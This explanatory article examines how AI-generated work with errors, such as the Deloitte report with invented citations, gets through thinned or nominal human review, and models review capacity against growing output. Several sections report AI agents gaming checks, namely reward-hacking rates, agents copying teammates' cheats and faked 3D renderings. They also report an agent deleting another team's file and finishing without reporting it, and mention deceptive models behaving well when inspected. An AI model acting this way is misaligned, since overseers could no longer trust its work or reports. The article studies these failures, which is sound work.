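# Low-quality AI work, reduced human oversight, and the institutions proposed to keep AI deployment accountable

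## What does it mean to take human review out of AI work?

Organisations now use AI systems to draft reports, software, court filings and decisions about individuals. In human review, a person examines this work before it takes effect and can reject or correct it. For example, a partner in a consultancy reviews a report before the client receives it, and a senior programmer reviews a change before it goes into the product. An organisation takes review out when it lets AI work take effect without this step, or when it keeps the step but the review can no longer stop work from taking effect.

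Human oversight is broader than review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its operation or output calls for action to reduce risk. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing review. An engineer who tracks the same tool's accuracy over months, and retrains it when accuracy drops, is doing oversight without reviewing any single report. Both usually work for or with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the developer that built it.

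### One report, from draft to correction

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software the government uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's report is a useful example because the government later released much of the correspondence.

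*The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government analysts, separates four roles: a commissioner who asks for the work and accepts it, an analyst who does it and checks it first, an assurer who checks it again independently, and an approver who confirms that the checking was adequate. It also distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the work is free of error and meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether it suits how it will be used. The guidance does not bind an Australian consultancy, but the same jobs exist in any such project.

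Deloitte described the drafting in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. Just before issuing the report, the team also used generative AI outside that agreement to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The analyst's own check comes at this stage and takes less effort than any other, since the person who chose a source can recognise a wrong title at a glance. Deloitte wrote that its staff were trained to compare AI output with source material, and that their review corrected some errors and missed others.

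The client reviewed the report next. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that, in the first week of July 2025, feedback was due by Wednesday evening, formatting fixes on Thursday and delivery on Friday. An official sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. None concerned whether a cited work existed. The official had evidently tried the links, but this check could not catch the invented books and articles because they had no links.

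After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found errors that insiders had missed and alerted the press, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 22 August a journalist asked about cited books and articles that did not exist. That day, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation that the report attributed to a federal judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs.

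Correcting the report took far more labour than the original check. Someone went through the references one by one and marked dozens for review, some for a wrong date or a misspelt name, others because the work could not be traced. Deloitte re-examined the report under its own Chief Risk Officer and maintained that its findings and recommendations stood, in a letter included in further papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The new version was replaced four months later, on 3 February 2026, again to make corrections, according to the publication page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

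Correcting the footnotes cannot settle whether the findings stand, which is a question of validation. Readers who cannot repeat the analysis of the code take the citations as a sign of how carefully the firm did the rest of the work. The department made a similar complaint, that the errors put the credibility of the recommendations at risk.

### Removed, thinned or nominal

An organisation can reduce human review of AI work in three ways. It can remove review, so that the model's output goes to the client or the court without a person checking it. It can keep the reviewer but allow less time per item. Or it can let review become nominal, so that someone signs off on work they lack the means to judge. More generally, oversight is nominal when it formally exists but the person responsible lacks the time, skill, information or authority to change the result.

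Human review often thins without anyone deciding to reduce it. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, describes workplaces where the author of a draft used to put in about 80 percent of the effort and the reviewer 20. With AI, the author's share has fallen below 20 percent and the reviewer's has risen above 80. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". These are impressions from an industry panel and talks with organisations, not measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. When reviewers don't have time to open the sources for each item, even an expert's review is nominal.

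What would a reviewer need in order to be more than nominal? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the person can actually change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task;
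- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

Gaube and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The worst case, in their view, is an arrangement that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. The organisation can still use such people to take the blame when harm occurs.

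Deloitte gave two different accounts of its review in its letters. In September 2025 it described a review that had missed some errors, which sounds like weak review. In its letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025), which chief executive Joanne Gorton signed on 14 October, it conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which sounds closer to removing review. The client could not have told from the report itself which had happened.

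Language models make confident errors that can mislead people even when no person or model intends it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, cites evidence that models report 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they are right, and that common training and evaluation methods reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Careless or mistaken output of this kind is the main subject here. Deliberate deception is a different problem, in which a model pursues a goal its users would reject and shapes its output so that they do not notice.

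The distinction between mistakes and deception matters for the design of checks. Mistakes occur whether or not anyone is checking, so a random sample gives a fair estimate of how common they are. A deceptive model might behave well wherever it expected inspection, and the sample would then underestimate how often it misbehaves. But both kinds of bad output get through when work takes effect without review by anyone able to judge it. Their effects can also be the same, since a reader who goes to the library for an invented book won't find it, whether the AI invented it by mistake or to deceive.

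### Bainbridge's ironies

The obvious remedy, having a person watch the machine work, disappoints for reasons that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of the expected result. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines it more plainly as a solution that increases the problem.

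Her argument begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and the easy ones are gone. The remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operator takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than average, but has had less practice for a long time.

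Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

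Even an operator who never tired would struggle to monitor a computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and it may process more factors, faster, than any person can follow. The operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

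Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it concerns real-time control. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, thinks most of it also applies to a person checking documents. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) that seldom errs is, for the person checking it, a source of information on which very little happens. That seems right for a reviewer with a long queue of mostly sound work. But a plant operator may have only seconds to act, while a report can wait for days, and Bainbridge observed that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Her argument therefore applies more strongly to hurried document review than to document review in general.

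Failures are harder to notice in the office than in the plant. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an invented citation has an author, a title, a publisher and page numbers, and looks like a real one.

### Why organisations cut review all the same

Managers have understandable reasons to remove human review, and speed is the most visible. Tate and Yang report that someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but a reviewer then needs hours to make it fit to send. A manager who measures time to delivery will conclude that the reviewer is the bottleneck. Another reason is cost. A senior manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang of a plan to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months and use AI tools to make up the difference.

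The best reason for removing human review is that AI work has improved. Margondai and colleagues discuss GDPval, a test in which OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks from their own jobs and grade the results without knowing who had produced them. Graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues put more weight on the roughly threefold improvement since the 2024 models than on that result. When work is nearly always right, checking it usually finds nothing and feels like a waste.

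The calculation has two problems. As Margondai and colleagues point out, claims that AI does such tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper count only the cost of running the model, and leave out the cost of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work. These figures therefore don't show how much a manager would save by removing review. The other problem is volume, most visibly in software, where AI writes a growing share of the code. If a firm halves its error rate but triples its output, it releases 50% more errors than before.

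### Four tests for a safeguard

Most people who depend on a piece of work cannot check it themselves. The department could not easily repeat Deloitte's analysis, and a jobseeker facing a penalty has even less chance. They rely on institutional safeguards, which are arrangements among people and organisations (law, audit, liability, professional duty, reputation) that give outsiders reason to trust the work. Legal duties of human oversight, such as the one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, are among these safeguards.

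Four questions help in judging whether a safeguard deserves trust. They are this reference's own reading aid, not an established standard.

1. Does someone with the capacity to judge look at the work?
2. Is that person independent of whoever gains from approval?
3. Does failure cost the party responsible?
4. Can those harmed have errors corrected?

Capacity covers the time, skill, information and authority that nominal oversight lacks. Independence matters because a capable reviewer whose bonus depends on delivery has a reason not to check closely; *The AQuA Book* always keeps analyst and assurer separate, even for quick and simple work. Cost gives the organisation a motive to pay for capacity and independence. Correction deals with the errors that still get through. All four questions concern how an arrangement is built, so a safeguard can pass them and still catch too few errors. Finding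 out whether it catches enough requires evidence of results.

The Deloitte case does poorly on capacity before release, because the people who looked at the report either missed the fabrications or were checking links. Its record on independence is mixed. The firm called its second examination independent, but its own Chief Risk Officer directed it, and the Australian Financial Review reported in *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) that the Finance Department had questioned the firm about whether the investigators were independent of the project team.

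After the failure, the department demanded that Deloitte refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, just over a fifth of the roughly A$440,000 fee, and by December the responsible partner was leaving the firm. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), officials were also reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved government supplier. Losing that listing would cost the firm far more than the refund.

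The report was corrected twice, but only after a newspaper enquired about it. The corrections depended on the department publishing the report and a specialist in welfare law reading the footnotes. If the report had stayed inside the department, the invented quotation would probably still be in it.

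## How much poor work gets through when AI output is not checked?

Nobody knows how much flawed AI work is in circulation, because unnoticed errors go unrecorded. The public knows about Deloitte's invented references only because an outside specialist read the footnotes. Researchers can measure only part of the problem, by asking workers what they have seen, counting errors that anyone can look up, and testing the models directly. Their results range from well under 1% of the references in academic papers to more than 80% of freelance projects, mostly because they counted different things.

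If an organisation produces V outputs in a month, a share p of them contain a consequential error, and checking catches each error with probability d, then checking finds V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on oversight, points out that institutions observe only the errors they find. If 50 of 1,000 reports contain an error, careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors find 40 and miss 10, while hurried reviewers who catch 20% find 10 and miss 40. If the reviewers went from careful to hurried, a manager who counted only the errors found would conclude that quality had improved.

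If nobody checks the output, d is zero and all V × p errors get through. Tests of models estimate p. Counts of errors in published work estimate how many remain after some checking, usually for only one type of error. Surveys measure neither quantity well, but they cover everyday office work that nobody audits.

### What workers report

The best-known survey concerns workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. The term comes from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, the researchers described such work, without naming it, to 1,150 US desk workers. Of these, 40% said they had encountered some in the past month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with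 each instance. Using respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated that workslop costs $186 a month per affected employee and that a large organisation could lose more than $9 million a year, which implies about 4,000 affected employees.

These figures depend on memory and on what people think of their colleagues' work. Some recipients will have blamed AI for a bad memo that a person wrote. Others will have mistaken empty work for good work and so not reported it. Employees also wrote poor memos long before AI, as Axios notes, so the 1 hour and 56 minutes does not measure the extra time lost because of AI. BetterUp, which ran the study with Stanford researchers, is a coaching company, so it has a commercial interest in workplace problems that coaching might fix.

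Among respondents who used AI at work, 18% admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful or of low effort or quality. This answer is harder to dismiss than the others because it reflects badly on the people who gave it. People tend to under-report their own faults, so the real share is probably higher.

Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of surveyed finance professionals believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The title overstates this result, because the respondents were individuals rather than firms and some of the errors may have stayed inside the firm. In addition, 46% of those who believed an error had got through chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". Macabacus, the company behind the survey, sells software to finance teams. Randall reports that it has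 75,000 users, but not how many people answered the survey.

In the finance survey, 85% of respondents said they spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated material before it goes to a client, so many of those who suspect that an error got through do check their material. The survey also found that 43% of junior staff (analysts and associates) said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the vice presidents and directors who review their work.

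### Invented references in published work

References are a good place to count errors because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and checking takes little knowledge of the subject.

For *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem built a tool that looks up each reference in several bibliographic databases and searches the web for any it can't find there. They ran it, at about four cents a paper, on papers that had passed peer review at four computer science conferences. A reference failed only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong; wrong years and small variations in names were ignored. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed. But in 2025, about one in twenty papers at USENIX Security and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least two references that were probably invented.

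Another count of fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025 was much lower. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and had people verify every reference that its software flagged. It found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, so about 1% of the scanned papers had at least one. The counts probably differ because the teams required different amounts of proof that a reference was fabricated. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper and let the references through.

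Invented references are becoming more common in conference papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 confirmed cases in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 a year later. These numbers are still small. Across all the venues in that study, the researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as fabrications.

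Automated counts can also be badly wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the audit and replaced the result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that the software had read citations from PDF files and often ran neighbouring text into the identifiers, so real references looked invented. When İlter used the bibliographies in the papers' source files instead, the count fell to 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the citations flagged in the first audit were fabricated. That audit had missed all 13 fabricated references, mostly because it extracted no citations from 16 of the papers.

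Nine of the 13 fabrications mixed parts of real publications. One cited ContrastiveMix, a real system, with a false title and false authors. Two carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted. Those identifiers led to real papers, so testing the links, as an Australian official did with Deloitte's report, would not have exposed either fabrication.

An invented reference is better evidence that nobody checked the text than that AI wrote it, because AI is not the only source of bad references. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a USENIX Security 2022 paper, from before the release of ChatGPT, that cites a conference paper nobody can find in that conference's proceedings. Fake references in biomedicine rose steeply in 2024, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* notes that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and changes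 in journal indexing may have contributed. It also cites earlier reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained some kind of error.

For government documents, the evidence is individual cases. Deloitte's report is the best documented, and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collects five in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents. Courts have had similar trouble with invented precedents. These cases can't show how often such errors get through, because they include only documents that someone read closely enough to catch the error.

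### Consistency and cheating in model tests

Model tests evaluate output before anyone has corrected it. The best models now do very well on a single attempt. Newer tests measure whether they do well every time and whether they did the task at all.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how often it would get all four variants in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter standard.

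Small error rates add up over 16 answers, but how much depends on how the errors are spread. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model on this test, was wrong 2.2% of the time. With randomly spread errors, it would have got 16 answers right in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Four tries instead of one raised its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so a user who ran the same question again would rarely have discovered the mistake. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from answers that varied between tries.

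The test probably understates how well models do ordinary office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right with pen and paper.

Accuracy tests also don't show whether a model will take a forbidden shortcut. Reward hacking, or cheating, means satisfying a check without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Someone who checked only the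 free space would have thought the task had gone well.

Rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across the 20 models. The table combines results from Kelly and colleagues with cheating rates from Gray Swan, from Faisal for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) for the two Claude models.

| Model | Developer | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | Runs with cheating |
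|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are about equally accurate on a single try, but Hydrogen cheated more than four times as often. Buyers therefore can't reliably predict from a model's accuracy how it will behave when a shortcut is available.

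The cheating rate also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed and 34% among agents that saw an AI reviewer reject a cheat. An agent's record when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

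### Whole projects

Most paid work takes longer than answering a test question. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a paid professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

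When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice the score of the next model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Part of the gain came from the set-up, in which a separate agent played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. US export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the rest. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models.

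Clients would reject some of the work counted in the 84% failure rate, such as a video that doesn't play or a drawing with half the rooms missing. Failures that look right at first are more worrying. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. A client who checked only the renderings would have paid for unusable work.

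AI does much better on tasks closer to research and office work, such as those in OpenAI's GDPval test. The research institute Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it uses for people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In a smaller trial that February, AI had failed every task. The 65% measures points earned on a marking scheme, not the share of tasks finished. If a research plan loses points for its choice of data, someone may have to redo most of it.

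### AI work compared with human work

None of these error rates shows that AI work is worse than what people would have produced, and in software it may no longer be worse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and internal systems as of May 2026. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, and Anthropic expects it to be better within a year. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

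These are opinions and internal measurements from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Another copy of Claude decided which coding sessions had succeeded, partly by whether the user had to correct anything, so a session with an unnoticed bug could count as a success. A blind count of the defects that surface in AI and human code over the following months would be much better evidence. Still, the engineers who gave these opinions have to build on the code, so they have good reason to notice if it is bad.

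Failure rates also fell on Humanity's First Exam. OpenAI's top model went from failing the 16-answer standard in 16.6% of question families (GPT-6 Astra) to 7.6% (GPT-6.2 Astra), and Anthropic's Fable models went from 50.3% (version 5.1) to 26.3% (version 5.2). Cheating may be falling even faster at some developers. Earlier in 2026, the testing organisation METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. By November, an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, although the two tests differ.

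An increase in output can still cancel out a lower error rate. The typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If each line is as likely to contain a bug as before, the company produces eight times as many bugs, and has to catch seven eighths of them to let through no more than it would have in 2024 without checking. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in useful work, but a line that adds little can still contain a bug.

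### Averages and rare failures

A low average error rate also doesn't protect someone relying on a particular paper, because the errors may be concentrated in a few papers. In İlter's corrected audit, an average of 0.14% of references were fabricated, but 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two of the 50 papers, and one of those papers had seven. Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in published research, describes a medical journal article in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

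The harm from errors is even more uneven. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model rated 79% of them as causing negligible or minor harm, 17% as hard to recover from, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, as causing irreversible or critical harm. People choose what to post, and nobody counted the runs that went well, so these figures can't show how often agents fail, but they suggest that most failures do little harm and a few do severe harm.

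A system with a lower error rate can still be far more dangerous to use unchecked, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose system A makes an error in 5% of reports, and each error costs $100 to fix. System B makes an error in only 1% of reports, but one in fifty of its errors costs $1 million. Over 1,000 reports, A's 50 errors would cost $5,000. B's ten errors would have an expected cost of about $200,000, almost all of it from the small chance of a $1 million error.

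Testing would probably not reveal B's disaster, which happens once in 5,000 reports. A trial of 1,000 reports would miss it about four times out of five. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 5,000, a tester would need about 15,000 reports without a disaster. Humanity's First Exam, a large test, collected 3,264 answers from each model, and Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios. Tests of this size can distinguish a good model from a bad one, but they are too small to show that a good model can safely be left unchecked on decisions where one mistake is ruinous.

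AI errors can also repeat across files and across models. Kelly and colleagues found that when models were given several variants of a question, different models tended to fail the same variant. In one case, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but nearly always got the other three right. Ten employees who each read a thousand files will make different mistakes, but one model that reads all ten thousand may misread every file with a particular unusual feature. A colleague who checks its work with another model may get the same wrong answer.

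Errors in medical AI output can be rare but serious. Naito cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A doctor who reads a few of these summaries will probably see nothing wrong and stop checking. Omissions are more common and harder to find. The doctor or the patient might question an invented allergy in the summary, but someone would have to open the full record to notice a missing one.

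## Why does review fall behind when output becomes cheap?

AI reduces the work of producing drafts, but it doesn't give reviewers more hours. An organisation can check everything properly only if its reviewers have enough time. Naito writes this as a condition, V × L ≤ C. V is again the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is review capacity, the reviewer time available in a period for checking at the required depth. Ten reviewers who each work 30 hours a week have a combined capacity of 300 hours. If a report takes two hours to check, they can review 150 a week.

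When V × L exceeds C, the organisation can leave some outputs unread, spend less time on each, or let them wait. Naito cites evidence of both delays and rushed review at patent offices. Examination at the European Patent Office took longer when the office had more work pending. In another study, patent examiners had fewer hours per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. That study predates generative AI, but it is good evidence that less time per item lowers detection probability, even among trained specialists.

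### More accurate work, more missed errors

Suppose a firm starts with the careful reviewers of the earlier example, who catch 80% of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs a month and miss 10. A better model then cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, and because drafting is now so cheap, the firm raises its output to 8,000 a month. Reviewer time stays the same, so reviewers can read only one output in eight. They still catch 80% of the errors in what they read, but that is only 16 of the 160 total errors, or 10%, and they miss the other 144.

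Most of the increase comes from thinner review. If the firm had hired enough people to read all 8,000 outputs with the same care, 32 errors would have got through, still more than three times as many as before. The chance that someone who receives a single output gets an undetected error also rises, from 1% to 1.8%, although the new model errs less than half as often. To get back to ten missed errors with the same reviewers, the firm would need a model with an error rate of about 0.14%.

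The number of errors found is misleading here too, since it falls from 40 a month to 16. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can start long before any particular failure gets through.

The example assumes that reviewers pick outputs at random and that L stays the same. Reviewers who can tell which outputs are risky and read those first will catch more than 10% of the errors, and a better model might change L. Naito divides L into three jobs. The reviewer first works out what kind of statement a passage makes, since a measurement and an opinion need different tests. The reviewer then judges it, and finally acts on the judgement, for example by writing a reasoned rejection or a software fix.

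Naito argues that greater accuracy reduces only the work of judging outputs, mostly because reviewers check less when errors are rare. The work of acting on outputs grows with the number accepted, and a general-purpose model can still produce any kind of statement. This is plausible, but nobody has measured whether L is rising or falling. A system that attached the exact source passage to every claim could reduce L considerably.

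### Hiring against compound growth

An organisation with spare capacity can absorb some growth, and Naito works out for how long. Let the load, V × L, start at W₀ and grow by a fixed percentage g each year, like savings at compound interest. Capacity starts at C₀ and grows by the same number of reviewers each year, a share a of the original staff. After t years the load is W₀(1 + g)^t and capacity is C₀(1 + at). The starting slack, s = C₀/W₀, is greater than 1. Load catches up with capacity when

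(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at).

Load always overtakes capacity eventually, and does so only once. Taking logarithms shows that load exceeds capacity exactly when f(t) = t ln(1 + g) − ln s − ln(1 + at) is positive. At t = 0, f equals −ln s, which is negative. It eventually becomes positive because t ln(1 + g) grows linearly while ln(1 + at) grows only logarithmically. The slope of f never decreases, so once f has risen above zero it cannot fall back to zero.

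If the organisation hires nobody (a = 0), the time until overload is ln s / ln(1 + g). Doubling the starting capacity adds ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or 2.6 years at 30% annual growth, regardless of the initial number of reviewers. The table gives the years until overload for different starting capacities.

| Starting capacity | Load grows 30% a year | Load grows 15% a year | Load grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
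| 2 times the load | 2.6 | 5.0 | 14.2 |
| 4 times the load | 5.3 | 9.9 | 28.4 |
| 8 times the load | 7.9 | 14.9 | 42.6 |

If the review load grows 30% a year, keeping up for each further 2.6 years requires twice as many new reviewers as the last. Steady hiring helps only a little. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds a tenth of its original staff every year keeps up for 3.9 years, compared with 2.6 if it hires no one. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay the shortfall by only 11.4 years.

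Slower growth multiplies the time left before overload rather than adding a fixed amount to it. A modest slowdown can still gain less time than hiring. For an office with twice the capacity it needs, halving growth from 30% to 15% gains 2.3 years, slightly less than doubling the staff. Cutting growth to 5% gains more than 11 years, and the office would need about 21 times as many reviewers to last that long at 30% growth. If growth stops, the office never becomes overloaded. This is why Naito proposes limiting what enters review.

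Review capacity could also keep up if it compounded as fast as AI output. With human reviewers, that means training new ones at the same rate.

### What the argument assumes

Naito acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, since compound growth always overtakes linear growth eventually. The argument therefore depends on whether load compounds and whether it grows faster than capacity. Naito describes V × L ≤ C as an uncalibrated hypothesis. An institution could calibrate it by plotting how often reviewers miss errors as they handle more items, and by planting known errors in their queue.

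The argument is meant for fields that meet four conditions:

- errors can do severe or irreversible harm;
- no mechanical check can establish that the work is correct;
- a human reviewer or the deployer answers for the errors that come to light;
- anyone can submit work, so volume can grow without regard to the number of reviewers.

Patent examination, court filings and academic peer review meet all four conditions. A hospital whose doctors use AI for diagnosis does not, because its caseload limits the volume. A company that produces its own AI drafts doesn't meet the last condition, because its managers decided how much work to generate and how many people would check it, though it can still miss 144 errors instead of 10.

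An earlier version of this argument, in *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), held that human review capacity has a biological limit that tools cannot raise, because someone must check the tools. Since output would keep growing past that limit, high-risk fields would have to use less AI as it became more capable. The later paper accepts that hiring, training and tools can raise capacity, and assumes only that load grows faster. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it might not hold if AI reviewers became reliable enough to work without a person checking them. Capacity could then grow as fast as computing power.

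Naito also used assumed growth rates to simulate how soon reviewers would be overloaded. Volume grew by 10% to 27% a year and L by 10% to 40%, while the institution added 10% to 20% of its original capacity each year. At the start, reviewers were busy at most half of the time. In the median run, load exceeded capacity in year five, and by year ten 82% of the work exceeded reviewers' capacity. No direct evidence supports the assumed growth in L. When Naito held L constant, overload still came within 30 years in 94.5% of runs, but an institution could change how it works in that time.

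The evidence on volume doesn't settle whether output will keep growing. A study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Naito points out that these are one-time increases. Total volume climbs while more authors adopt the tools, but if it then levels off, a single round of hiring might be enough for review to catch up. The theorem applies only if something else, such as better agents, keeps raising output.

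### Code review on GitHub

Software projects keep a public record of who looked at each change, so researchers can see what happened to review as output grew. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories on GitHub belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Projects merged about 54,000 pull requests (proposed changes) in the first quarter of 2024 and 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

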